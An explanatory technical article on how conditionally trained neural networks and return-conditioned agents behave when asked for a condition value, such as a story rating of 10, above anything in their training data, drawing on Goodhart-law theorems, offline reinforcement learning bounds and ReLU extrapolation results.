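# How neural networks respond to condition values outside their training range

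## Condition values and what counts as outside the training range

Conditional training teaches a neural network to produce outputs of a requested kind. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs resemble a set of examples. In conditional training, each example comes with a label that describes it, such as a star rating, a game score or the word "good". The network receives this label, called the condition value, along with the rest of its input. After training, a user supplies a condition value and the network produces the sort of output that went with it in the examples. The highest condition value in the training data is called the observed maximum.

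The method has three main uses. Agents, which are programs that act step by step in a game or a simulated robot, learn from recorded episodes labelled with their return, the total reward collected, and then receive a target return. Developers of language models label text with reward scores or quality tags. Developers of image generators train on pictures labelled with viewers' ratings and then request a high rating. In all three uses, someone eventually requests a value above the highest in the training data, because the labels were added to get better results.

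Suppose a developer trains a language model on a large collection of short stories, each paired with its reader rating on a 10-point scale. The ratings include every whole number from 1 to 8 but no 9s or 10s, and they average about 5. The developer then asks the model for a story rated 10.

### Learning a distribution for each value

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text: a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. For every token in its vocabulary the model holds an embedding, a learned list of numbers (a vector) that stands for that token inside the network. The layers of the network transform the embeddings of the text so far and end by giving each possible next token a logit, a raw score. A formula named softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

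$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Softmax converts any finite logits into positive probabilities that add up to 1. For example, if only three tokens were possible and their logits were 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A model that receives a strange input therefore still generates text instead of stopping with an error.

Training works by lowering a number, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the examples. For language models the loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example above it would be 0.41 if the first token came next and 2.41 if the third did. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, wrote down the conditional version for a language model of 1.63 billion parameters (another word for weights). With $x_i^k$ for the $i$-th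 token of text $k$, $x_{<i}^k$ for the tokens before it and $c^k$ for that text's condition value, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i^k \mid x_{<i}^k, c^k)$$

Conditioning on $c$ is the only difference from ordinary language modelling. As the loss falls, the model's distribution for each value of $c$ moves toward the distribution of the training texts with that value. The story model ends up with something like eight overlapping distributions, one for each rating from 1 to 8.

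Without the ratings, the model would learn a blend of all eight, and a story drawn from the blend would usually be mediocre. The story would also depend heavily on its opening. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a source label, the model has to infer the source from the text so far, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift everything that follows toward that style. Making the source an input lets the user set it.

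A developer could also discard every story below 8 and train on the rest, but that leaves less data, and a model can still learn grammar, plot and vocabulary from weak stories. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared filtering with conditional training on models of 124 million parameters, which are tiny by present standards. For one task, a classifier scored each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of the sentence according to its score. Text generated from the "good" tag had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training. Filtering beat conditional training on only one of the three tasks, following a style guide for Python code. Across the three tasks, conditional training gave the best trade-off between clean output and general ability,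 which the researchers measured as closeness to GPT-3, a much larger model. Castillo and colleagues have since extended the method from two tags to 844 features of the upcoming text.

People routinely set condition labels high. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applied the SteerLM method for training chat models to a 70-billion-parameter model, using training answers scored from 0 to 4 for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. To generate answers, the researchers set creativity, humour and toxicity to 0 and every other attribute to 4. Since 4 is the top of the scale, these requests stay within the training range. A request can fall outside that range when the scale extends past the data, as it does for the stories, or has no upper limit, as with the score in many games.

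### Four ways for a value to enter a model

The value can enter as a scalar input, a single number that the network multiplies by learned weights. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) feeds target returns to its agents this way. In the simplest form, the network turns the value $c$ into the vector $c\,w + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned. A story rated 8 gives $8w + b$, and the request for 10 gives $10w + b$, which lies further along the same straight line. The network can compute this vector even though no training story produced it.

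A developer can instead write the value as digits in text. Some of the product reviews in the training data of Keskar and colleagues contain a line such as "Rating: 4.0", which the model reads and generates like any other text. With this method, a request for a story begins with "Rating: 10". The digits may reach the network as one token or two, and nothing in the architecture marks 10 as larger than 8, so the model can only learn the order from how people use numbers in writing. A model trained on web text before the story collection has already processed many reviews that give a score of ten out of ten, so "10" is outside the range of the stories but not new to the model.

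With tags, such as the "good" and "bad" markers of Korbak and colleagues, each value gets its own symbol and its own embedding. The story model would have one tag for each rating, and the tag for 10 would be a separate entry in the embedding table with no built-in relation to the tag for 8. No training story had the tag for 10, so the model has no examples to learn it from. Coarse tags can hide where the training data ends. The "good" tag covers every sentence above a threshold, from the merely acceptable to the best, and there is no tag for anything better than good.

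The last route needs no special training and leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts scored examples in the prompt, say five stories with ratings between 3 and 8, and then asks for a 10. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Reward Is Enough*. They gave a language model a numerical reward after each answer and included all earlier answers and their rewards in the next prompt. The answers improved as the prompt grew. In this setting, the relevant range is the range of scores in the prompt.

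| Encoding | A story rated 8 | The request for 10 | What is new in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar input | The number 8 times learned weights | The number 10 times the same weights | The size of the number |
| Digits in text | "Rating: 8" before the story | "Rating: 10" before an empty page | The pairing of these digits with a story from this collection |
| Tag | The symbol for 8, with its own embedding | The symbol for 10, with its own embedding | The symbol itself |
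| Scored examples in the prompt | One of several stories in the prompt, with its score | A closing line that asks for a 10 | A score above every score in the prompt |

Developers choose how to feed a condition value to a network, and the kind of quantity does not determine that choice. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) compares several ways to feed a numerical risk level to the same model of about 70 million parameters. Writing the level as a prefix in the prompt adds no parameters. Conditioning in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, adds 0.74 million, and conditioning at the logits adds 2.03 million.

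### What "outside" can mean

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, give a definition that is precise enough to work with. The support is the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. Let $g$ be the true function that the network $f$ is supposed to learn, and let $\mathcal{P}$ be a distribution over inputs outside the support. The extrapolation error is the average loss between the two out there:

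$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\ell(f(x), g(x))\right]$$

In this definition, $x$ is the whole input. For the story model, it includes the rating, the requested subject and any opening lines, so the support is a set of combinations of these. The definition also assumes that a right answer exists outside the support. This seems reasonable in principle for stories, since there are stories that these readers would have rated 10, although the collection contains none of them. Extrapolation is whatever the trained model outputs for inputs outside the support, whether or not it is close to the right answer.

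People use "outside the training data" for at least four situations, and they call for different expectations.

One case is a gap inside the range. Suppose the readers had given scores of 4 and 6 but never 5. A request for 5 would then fall outside the support, and blending the neighbours would be a reasonable guess. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* includes a baseline that does this by interpolating linearly between the logits of two models trained at fixed risk levels near the requested one. A network with a scalar input can do something similar without a second model. This is harder with tags, because only the people who named them know that the tag for 5 belongs between those for 4 and 6.

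The request for 10, by contrast, lies beyond the edge of the data and has examples on one side only, so the network cannot interpolate. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a target return far above any in the data as "an extrapolation request" and points out that the training objective does not constrain what the agent then does. Distance plausibly matters too. A request for 9 is one step past the data, while a request for 50, which a scalar input would also accept, is very far from it.

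A condition value can be common in the training data but never appear in a particular context. If every ghost story in the collection were rated 4 or less, a request for a ghost story rated 8 would be outside the range for ghost stories, even if many other stories were rated 8. A check of the ratings alone would miss this. Xu and colleagues mention a collection of images in which camels appear only in deserts; a model trained on it may go wrong on camels elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' setting of 4 on nearly every attribute may be a mild example of the same problem. In the answers that they had people score, complexity averaged 1.44 and verbosity 1.53, so answers with a 4 on every attribute were probably scarce.

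Such pairings do not always give bad results. Keskar and colleagues combined the control code for an online politics forum with an opening in French, a pairing they did not find in the training data, and presented the output as an example of successful mixing, though it is a single hand-picked sample. Castillo and colleagues address the problem during training by splicing together segments of different documents, so that the preceding text is often a poor guide to what comes next and the model has to rely on the condition values.

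In the fourth situation, the user asks for an ordinary label value, but the model can produce something better than any training example. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a small example in which an agent has to find the shortest path through a graph. The training data were random walks, with no expert demonstrations. At test time the model generated its own return values, biased toward high ones, and then the actions to match, and it found optimal paths. An optimal path need not be the same as any single walk in the data, since the model can join good stretches of different walks. Similarly, the story model might combine the plotting of one story with the dialogue of another and, when asked for an 8, write a story that readers would rate 9.

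Conversely, a request for 10 may yield a story that readers would rate 6. The training loss measures only how well the model predicts existing text from its label, not the quality of what the model generates. *HelpSteer2* (2024) lists as a limitation of the original SteerLM method that it does not enforce a match between answers and requested scores, and proposes further training, guided by a model that scores answers, to bring them into line. Requested and achieved quality can therefore differ even for values well inside the training range.

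### Three possible responses to a request for 10

The developer can find out what the story model does by requesting many stories at each rating, having new readers score them without knowing the requested ratings, and plotting the scores against the requests. Chen and colleagues similarly plotted their agents' achieved return against target return. Suppose the line for the stories rises steadily from 1 to 8. Beyond 8, it can go three ways.

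The trend may continue, so that a request for 10 brings stories that readers rate 9 or 10. Ratings may also level off, so that a request for 10 gives the same result as a request for 8. Or ratings may drop. Two different failures can look alike on the plot: the text may degenerate into repetition or nonsense, or the model may ignore the unfamiliar value and write a competent but dull story typical of the collection, which readers would rate about 5. A model could show more than one of these responses, such as a slight rise at 9 and a sharp drop at 50.

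The training loss does not distinguish between these responses. It is a sum over stories rated 1 to 8, so two models that make the same predictions on all of those stories have the same loss, even if they respond differently to a request for a story rated 10.

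## What the training data say about a value that never occurred

The story model learns one distribution of stories for each rating from 1 to 8. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability around, describes where each of these distributions comes from. With $x$ for a kind of story and $c$ for a rating,

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x)\,p(c \mid x)}{p(c)}$$

The numerator is the share of stories of kind $x$ times the chance that readers give such a story the rating $c$. The denominator is the share of all stories with that rating. If 10% of all stories end in a twist, 30% of those are rated 8, and 5% of all stories are rated 8, then 0.10 × 0.30 / 0.05, or 60%, of the stories rated 8 end in a twist.

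For a rating of 10, the same calculation is 0.10 × 0 / 0, which is undefined, not zero. Multiplying both sides of the formula by $p(c)$ shows why. The equation becomes $p(x \mid c) \times 0 = p(x) \times 0$, which every possible distribution of stories satisfies.

If the readers never gave a rating of 10, the training loss has no term for it, whether or not they could have given one.

### Two models with the same loss

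To see how far two models with the same loss can disagree at 10, suppose that they decide only whether a story ends in a twist. Each computes a logit $z$ for a twist, against a fixed logit of 0 for any other ending:

$$z_A = 0.5c - 4 \qquad\qquad z_B = 0.5c - 4 - 6\max(0,\, c - 9)$$

The extra term in model B is zero for every rating up to 9. Both models therefore write a twist 3% of the time at a rating of 1, 18% at 5 and 50% at 8, and they have the same loss on every story in the collection. At a rating of 10, model A has a logit of 1 and writes a twist 73% of the time. Model B has a logit of −5 and writes a twist less than 1% of the time.

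Adding another million stories with ratings from 1 to 8 would not distinguish the models. Training would not correct the extra term either, because gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a weight only if the change would affect the loss on some example. Anyone who prefers model A does so for a reason outside the data, probably its simpler formula.

### An assumption that fixes the answer

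Sometimes the outside reason is explicit enough to calculate with. Suppose every story has a true quality, that quality across the collection follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean 5 and variance 1, and that each rating equals the quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this situation. With $V$ for quality and $X$ for the error, it reduces here to

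$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid c] = 5 + (c - 5)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

A rating of 10 lies 5 points above the mean. Quality and error have equal variance, so each accounts for half of those points on average, and the expected quality is 7.5. If the readers were less reliable, with an error variance of 4, the expected quality would be 6.

Under this assumption, about one story in 5,000 would receive a 10 or more, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is small but no longer zero. The assumption also affects predictions inside the observed range. A rating of 8 implies an expected quality of 6.5, so a perfectly trained model would write stories of about 6.5 when asked for an 8. On the plot of achieved against requested ratings, the line would rise by half a point for each point requested, and it would continue at that slope beyond 8. For a request of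 50, the formula gives a quality of 27.5. The result at 10, like this one, comes from the assumption and not from any story.

### Ratings with heavy-tailed errors

The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa examined this in *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?* (2023), a post about Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also treated a score as true value plus independent error and asked what true value to expect from an item with a very high score.

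Normal distributions thin out so fast that, of the outcomes at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least five above it. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score therefore most likely comes from moderately high quality combined with a moderately large positive error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, an extreme score is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from that combination.

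The story example shows how large the effect can be. Quality stays as before, but the errors now follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than a normal distribution, scaled so that half of all errors are still smaller than one point.

| Rating | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
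| 20 | 12.5 | 5.1 |

If rating errors followed a Cauchy distribution, a perfectly trained model would write slightly worse stories when asked for a 10 than when asked for an 8, and average stories when asked for scores far above that. Errors on a scale that stops at 10 cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense, but a few readers who give every story a 10 would have much the same effect. A careful panel could re-score the stories rated 7 and 8 to check whether quality is already levelling off there, though a steady rise up to 8 would not rule out careless 10s.

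In Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the argument became a pair of theorems about conditioning on a score of at least $t$. In both theorems quality $V$ and error $X$ are independent and $V$ has a finite mean. For the bad case, the error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed, and the tail of $V$ must be lighter than the tail of $X$ by more than a factor of $t$. Then

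$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

so that an extreme score carries no information about expected quality. For the good case, the chance of an error above $t+1$ must become negligible next to the chance of one above $t$, as it does for normal errors. Expected quality then grows without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved separately that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure.

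"Catastrophic" may be too strong for a return to the average. A commenter on the original post objected that ending up back where you started is not very bad, and the reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill entirely. Another objection was that optimising for a score differs from conditioning on it. That objection matters less here than it did for the post, because conditional training teaches a model to imitate the conditional distribution.

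Kwa and colleagues found that reward models, which are networks that score text, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a chat model. That suggests the errors are light-tailed, although they could search only a tiny part of the space of possible texts. Yet Gao and colleagues found that when they optimised against a reward model, the true reward rose and then fell. With independent normal errors, it could only have risen. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall in setups without a reward model.

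Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that errors depend on quality, and they describe a case where this dependence causes the problem even without heavy tails. Suppose readers rate very good and very bad stories exactly, but rate stories with a quality between 4 and 6 erratically, with an error variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. A story rated 10 then has an expected quality of about 5.3, and no rating implies an expected quality above 6. If readers were equally erratic about all stories, a 10 would imply 6. Judging good stories more accurately lowers the expected quality of a story rated 10, because an excellent story can no longer get a 10 by luck, while a middling one still can.

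### The guarantee for agents

Agents raise the same problem, and for them there is a theorem that states how much data a target needs. The agents in question learn from recorded episodes, in the way Chen and colleagues' do, to imitate the action that followed a given state and return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived what such an agent does with unlimited data and a perfect fit. In state $s$, with a target return of $f(s)$, it chooses action $a$ with probability

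$$\pi_f(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(f(s) \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(f(s) \mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is the rule that chose the actions in the recordings and $P_\beta$ denotes probabilities under that rule. This is Bayes' rule again. The agent takes the recorded mix of actions and gives more weight to those that often led to the target. If no episode through $s$ could reach the target, the denominator is zero.

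The theorem concerns episodes of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and it has three assumptions. The first is return coverage: from every starting state, a share of at least $\alpha_f$ of the recorded behaviour must achieve exactly the target return. The environment must also be nearly deterministic, so that each action has its usual result except with probability at most $\epsilon$. Finally, the target must shrink by each reward as the agent collects it. Then the gap between the average target and the agent's expected return $J(\pi_f)$ satisfies

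$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2$$

For a 10-step episode with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the agent falls short by at most 0.4 points if half of the recorded episodes reach the target, and by at most 1.2 points if a tenth do. If one in a hundred does, the bound is 10.2 points, which excludes nothing because no return can exceed 10. As the fraction approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity, and at zero the theorem no longer applies. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with examples that the bound is tight up to constant factors, so in general a better proof could improve it only by a constant factor.

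One of these examples involves a single decision. Action 1 always returns 0.99, while action 2 returns 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0. The recordings contain both actions equally often. Every episode with a return of 1 came from action 2, so an agent with a target of 1 always chooses action 2 and gets an average return of 0.01. Conditioning on the highest return selects the gamble because of luck in the environment, which has the same effect here as error in the ratings did for the stories.

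In a fully deterministic environment $\epsilon$ is zero, and the agent hits its target at any coverage above zero, provided that it has unlimited data. With limited data, coverage matters again. The trained agent can then fall short of the ideal one by up to

$$\frac{C_f}{\alpha_f}H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

where $L$ measures how far its predictions are from the ideal ones and $C_f$ limits how much more often the ideal agent visits any state than the recordings do. Coverage now has to hold in every state, not only at the start. It can be extremely thin. In a deterministic example with four states, the agent prefers the better first action only if its target is above $H/2$, and the recorded behaviour achieves such a return at most once in $10^{H/2}$ episodes. For 20 steps that is once in ten billion.

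In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to continuous returns, using densities because any exact value has probability zero. They still assume a positive density at the target, and they note that the Bayes formula can be ill-defined where the density is zero.

### A reachable return that no episode shows

A target above the observed maximum might seem hopeless only because it is unreachable. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, give a small example in which it is perfectly reachable. There are three states in a row, and an episode has two steps. Either action moves the agent to the next state. Action 1 pays nothing and action 2 pays 1 point, so choosing action 2 twice yields the best possible return, 2. The data consist of two episodes:

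| Episode | Action in state 1 | Return still to come | Action in state 2 | Return still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each "return still to come" is the agent's label when it chooses the action beside it. The recordings include both actions in both states where the agent has a choice, so nothing about the environment is missing. But from state 1 each action appears once, and the return is 1 both times. With a target of 1, the agent therefore picks each action half the time.

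With a target of 2, an agent that begins with action 2 collects 1 point, and its remaining target falls to 1. Episode A shows that action 2 comes next, so the agent reaches 2. If it begins with action 1, it can still get at most 1. The result depends on the first action, but no label links either first action to a 2. Zhou and colleagues assume that an agent with an unfamiliar target falls back on a mixture of the actions recorded for the same state. Under that assumption, the agent chooses the wrong first action half the time.

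Another network might happen to guess right, but Zhou and colleagues also prove that no way of guessing works in every environment. The shortest version of their construction has one state, two actions (left and right) and two steps. In one environment, right pays 1 point at the first step and left pays 1 point at the second. In the other, left pays 1 point at both steps. They record "left, left" and "right, right" in the first environment, and "left, right" and "right, left" in the second. Once each action is labelled with the points still to come, both sets of recordings contain the same four entries: left with 1 and right with 1 at the first step, and left with 1 and right with 0 at the second. An agent that sees only the current state and the remaining return therefore learns the same thing from either set. The best first action is right in one environment and left in the other, so in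 at least one of them the agent expects to lose half a point or more out of a possible 2.

The individual rewards would have answered the question. In episode A, the return still to come stays at 1 after action 1, so the reward for that action must have been 0. In episode B, it drops from 1 to 0 after action 2, so the reward for that action must have been 1. Dynamic programming uses these links between steps by valuing each action as its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to.

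Zhou and colleagues keep return labels but change the data. They train one model to predict the environment and another to imitate the recorded behaviour, use them together to simulate new episodes, keep those whose predicted return is above the best recorded one, and train the agent on these. In a simulated maze where the best recorded return was 71.8, their agent averaged 91.5 over four training runs, compared with 57.2 for a Decision Transformer. The high target was within the training range by the time the agent received it. The method depends on the quality of the simulation. On a robot task, using a simpler network to predict the environment reduced the success rate from 48% to zero.

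### What the data leave to the network

A network fits some patterns more readily than others, and this preference, its inductive bias, can determine how it responds to an unseen value when the training data do not. Brandfonbrener and colleagues accept this in principle. They write that if the set of functions an agent can learn is small and well structured, it can learn something about high returns from episodes with low ones.

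Their own test of the idea was discouraging. They recorded episodes in which an agent had to join pieces of two different routes to reach a goal, and then set a target return that no episode from the starting area had achieved. A simple network performed almost as well as dynamic programming. They then added a third kind of episode, which led from the same starting area in another direction, and the network failed. It had apparently been following the most common behaviour, which happened to lead the right way in the easier version. A network can therefore succeed on an unseen value even though it ignores that value.

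Pretraining is a better source of the missing information, at least for the story model. Reviews in web text include the 10s that the collection lacks, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is no longer zero. But the model learns from them to associate "10" with whatever web users praise, and those users are not the readers who rated the stories. Some are fans, friends of the author or people making a joke, so the problem of careless 10s returns.

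Thomas and Kwa advise anyone who selects on a flawed score to have either a reason to believe that its errors are light-tailed or an explanation of why inductive bias or a dependence between error and value works in their favour. Kwa added in the discussion that there is no particular reason for a network trained only on the score to favour true value over error unless someone engineers that preference. A developer who requests a 10 likewise needs a reason to expect the network's tendency to work in their favour, since model B above has a tendency too. With a scalar input, for example, common networks tend to continue in a straight line, and they would do so even if the readers' enthusiasm levelled off at 8.

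## Numbers fed in as a single input: why ReLU networks continue in a straight line

If a network that receives the rating as a number consists of ReLU units, its output far from the training data follows a straight line. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. The ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged:

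$$\operatorname{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

### Three units worked by hand

The following network has one input, the rating $c$, and three units:

$$f(c) = \operatorname{ReLU}(c) + \operatorname{ReLU}(c-3) - 1.5\operatorname{ReLU}(c-6)$$

At a rating of 2, only $\operatorname{ReLU}(c)$ is above zero, and the output rises by 1 per rating point. The unit that switches on at a rating of 3 adds 1 to this slope, and the unit that switches on at 6 subtracts 1.5.

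| Rating | Slope | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 | $c$ |
| 3 to 6 | 2 | $2c - 3$ |
| above 6 | 0.5 | $0.5c + 6$ |

No unit switches on or off above a rating of 6, so the output rises by 0.5 per point from there on. It is 10 at a rating of 8, 11 at 10 and 31 at 50. Between 0 and 8 the output rises by 1.25 per point on average, and extending that trend would give 12.5 at a rating of 10. The network gives 11 because it continues at the slope it has at the edge of the data.

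Errors near the edge of the training range grow with distance beyond it. Suppose stories rated 8 are rare and a little unusual, so the network learns an output of 10.5 at a rating of 8, which is half a point too high, and the correct 9.5 at 7. Its final slope is then 1 instead of 0.5. The output at 10 becomes 12.5, which is 1.5 too high, and the output at 50 becomes 52.5, which is 21.5 too high.

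More stories rated 1 to 8 would help correct that slope. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues trained networks of twelve ReLU units on the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3 in *Exactness at Inference* (2026). When the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the number of bends the network used rose only from 10 to 12, but its error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places.

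### Every ReLU network has a last piece

Large networks behave the same way, though they have too many pieces to write out by hand. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a short argument that works for any number of inputs and layers.

For any given input, each unit in the network is either on or off. Inputs with the same pattern of on and off units form a region, and within a region the network multiplies the input by fixed weights and adds a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so there are finitely many regions. Each region is also convex, which means that a straight path between two points in it never leaves it. If the input moves outward along a straight line, it therefore can't return to a region it has left, so it must eventually enter one it never leaves. From there on, the output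 follows a straight line.

The argument holds for any straight path, including the one on which only the rating grows. It does not determine the slope of the last piece, which may be zero. For example, adding a fourth unit, $-0.5\operatorname{ReLU}(c-8)$, to the three-unit network would leave its output unchanged at ratings up to 8 and hold it at 10 for all higher ratings.

*Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation* (Hong and Kratsios, 2024) proves that, for any set of data points with a single input, there is a ReLU network that passes through every point, runs straight between neighbours and stays constant outside the range. For eight points, the construction needs at most 6 units per layer and 40 nonzero weights. A ReLU network can therefore represent either ratings that level off after 8 or ratings that keep rising, and which one a developer gets depends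 on training.

### How soon the line begins

The last bend could in principle lie at 9 or at nine million. Xu and colleagues looked at what gradient descent actually produces, and proved that the network's slope settles at a definite rate. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be any direction from the origin, so that $t\mathbf{v}$ is the point at distance $t$ in that direction. There is a constant $\beta_{\mathbf{v}}$, which depends on the direction and the training data, such that for any further step of length $h$,

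$$\frac{f((t+h)\mathbf{v}) - f(t\mathbf{v})}{h} = \beta_{\mathbf{v}} + O(1/t)$$

The fraction is the average slope over the step. The last term is the difference between that average and the final slope. It shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, so going ten times as far out cuts it to about a tenth.

The theorem assumes a network with two layers of weights, trained on squared loss, the average squared difference between prediction and right answer. It also assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights with a particular scaling, and learns in infinitesimally small steps. Each weight then moves so little during training that the units practically keep the on and off boundaries they started with. Training only sets the coefficients of a huge, fixed collection of simple functions, each of which is zero on one side of a boundary and linear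 on the other. Gradient descent arrives at the combination that fits the data with the smallest coefficients. Equivalently, the network predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training example, as measured by the tangent kernel.

The $1/t$ comes from the boundaries where units switch on or off. With a single input, a unit with weight $w$ and constant $b$ is on at distance $t$ if $wt + b$ is positive, or equivalently if $w + b/t$ is positive. As $t$ grows, $b/t$ shrinks, and eventually the sign of $w$ alone determines whether the unit is on. If $w$ and $b$ are random draws from the same normal distribution, the share of units that have not yet reached their final state is $\arctan(1/t)/\pi$, which is 25% at a distance of 1, 4.0% at 8, 3.2% at 10 and 0.3% at 100. Fewer than 1% of the units would switch between ratings of 8 and 10, so the line would hardly bend there.

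Real networks have finite width and often more layers, so Xu and colleagues also measured the effect. They trained networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, in over 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network, they followed 5,000 random directions outward from the edge of the training range, to a distance of ten times the size of the range. They fitted a straight line to the outputs and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for. They report $R^2$ above 0.99 in all cases in the main text, but in more than 96% of cases in the appendix. These values are slightly weaker evidence of a straight line than they seem, because over the same stretch the curve $x^2$ would score about 0.96 and a square root 0.98. But an $R^2$ of 0.99 still allows little curvature.

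### Targets that a straight line misses

A network that continues in a straight line makes errors outside the training range if the true function curves there. The networks fitted quadratic, cosine and square-root functions within the range but failed to extrapolate them. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, because that function is a straight line in every direction from the origin.

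How much the curve matters depends on how far the request lies from the data. Suppose a network has learned a curve perfectly up to 8 and then continues with the slope that the curve has there:

| Right answer | At 10: true | At 10: straight line | At 50: true | At 50: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c^2$ | 100 | 96 | 2,500 | 736 |
| $\sqrt{c}$ | 3.16 | 3.18 | 7.07 | 10.25 |

In both cases the error is small at 10, but at 50 the network's output is far too low for the quadratic and far too high for the square root. The square root is more relevant to a rating, since each further point adds less than the one before. With a cosine, the result depends on whether the curve was rising or falling where the data ended.

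A developer can avoid some of this by changing the input. If quality grows with the square root of the rating, a network that receives $\sqrt{c}$ instead of $c$ only has to learn a straight line, which it can continue correctly. Xu and colleagues tried this idea on the motion of stars under gravity, training on systems with a central mass of 100 kg and testing on systems with 200 kg. A network that received raw masses and positions did badly on the heavier systems. It did better when it received the mass divided by the cube of the distance, multiplied by the displacement, which is the curved part of the law of gravity computed in advance. Developers can't do the same for story ratings above 8, because nobody knows the corresponding law.

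### When the right answer is itself a line

In the earlier example with normally distributed quality and rating errors, expected quality rose by half a point per rating point at every rating, so a network that predicted quality from the rating would need to learn a straight line. Xu and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions about width and loss, a network recovers a linear target everywhere, including far beyond the data, as the number of examples grows. This requires the training distribution to cover every direction, meaning that its support must contain a connected set that every ray from the origin passes through.

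A single input has only two directions from zero, up and down. Ratings from 1 to 8 cover only the upward direction, so they fail the condition. They also fail it because whole numbers do not form a connected set. A companion result shows that, with $d$ inputs, exact recovery needs only $2d$ examples, provided that they consist of $d$ perpendicular vectors and their opposites. For a single input, two examples such as −3 and 3 are enough. A developer who subtracts 5 from every rating gets inputs from −4 to 3, which include such pairs. The developer can also subtract the average quality from the outputs, since the result covers lines through zero. The request for 10 then becomes a request for 5, which is still outside the training range but is covered by the guarantee.

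The guarantee applies to a network whose only input is the rating. For it to apply to the story model, the training data would have to cover every direction in the space of all the model's inputs together. A collection without highly rated ghost stories is missing a whole set of input combinations, and subtracting 5 from the ratings does not add them.

Experiments by Xu and colleagues support the condition. They trained networks on linear functions of 1, 2 or 32 inputs, with values up to 5 or 10, and tested them on values up to 20 or 50. The error outside the training range was small when the training inputs covered all directions, and much larger when some inputs were always positive, always negative or fixed at 0.1. These tests are harsher than a request for a 10. A network that had seen only positive values also had to handle negative ones, and the averaged error does not separate those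 from larger positive values. The input fixed at 0.1 is more worrying for conditional training, because if every story in a collection had the same rating, a network could not learn what a higher rating changes, however many stories it saw.

### From a straight line to near-certainty

Suppose that at some point in a story a language model has only two possible tokens, and that the logit of one exceeds the logit of the other by $0.5c - 2$. Softmax then gives the favoured token the probability

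$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(0.5c - 2))}$$

| Rating requested | Logit difference | Probability of the favoured token | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.88 | 21% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.95 | 9% |
| 20 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.07% |

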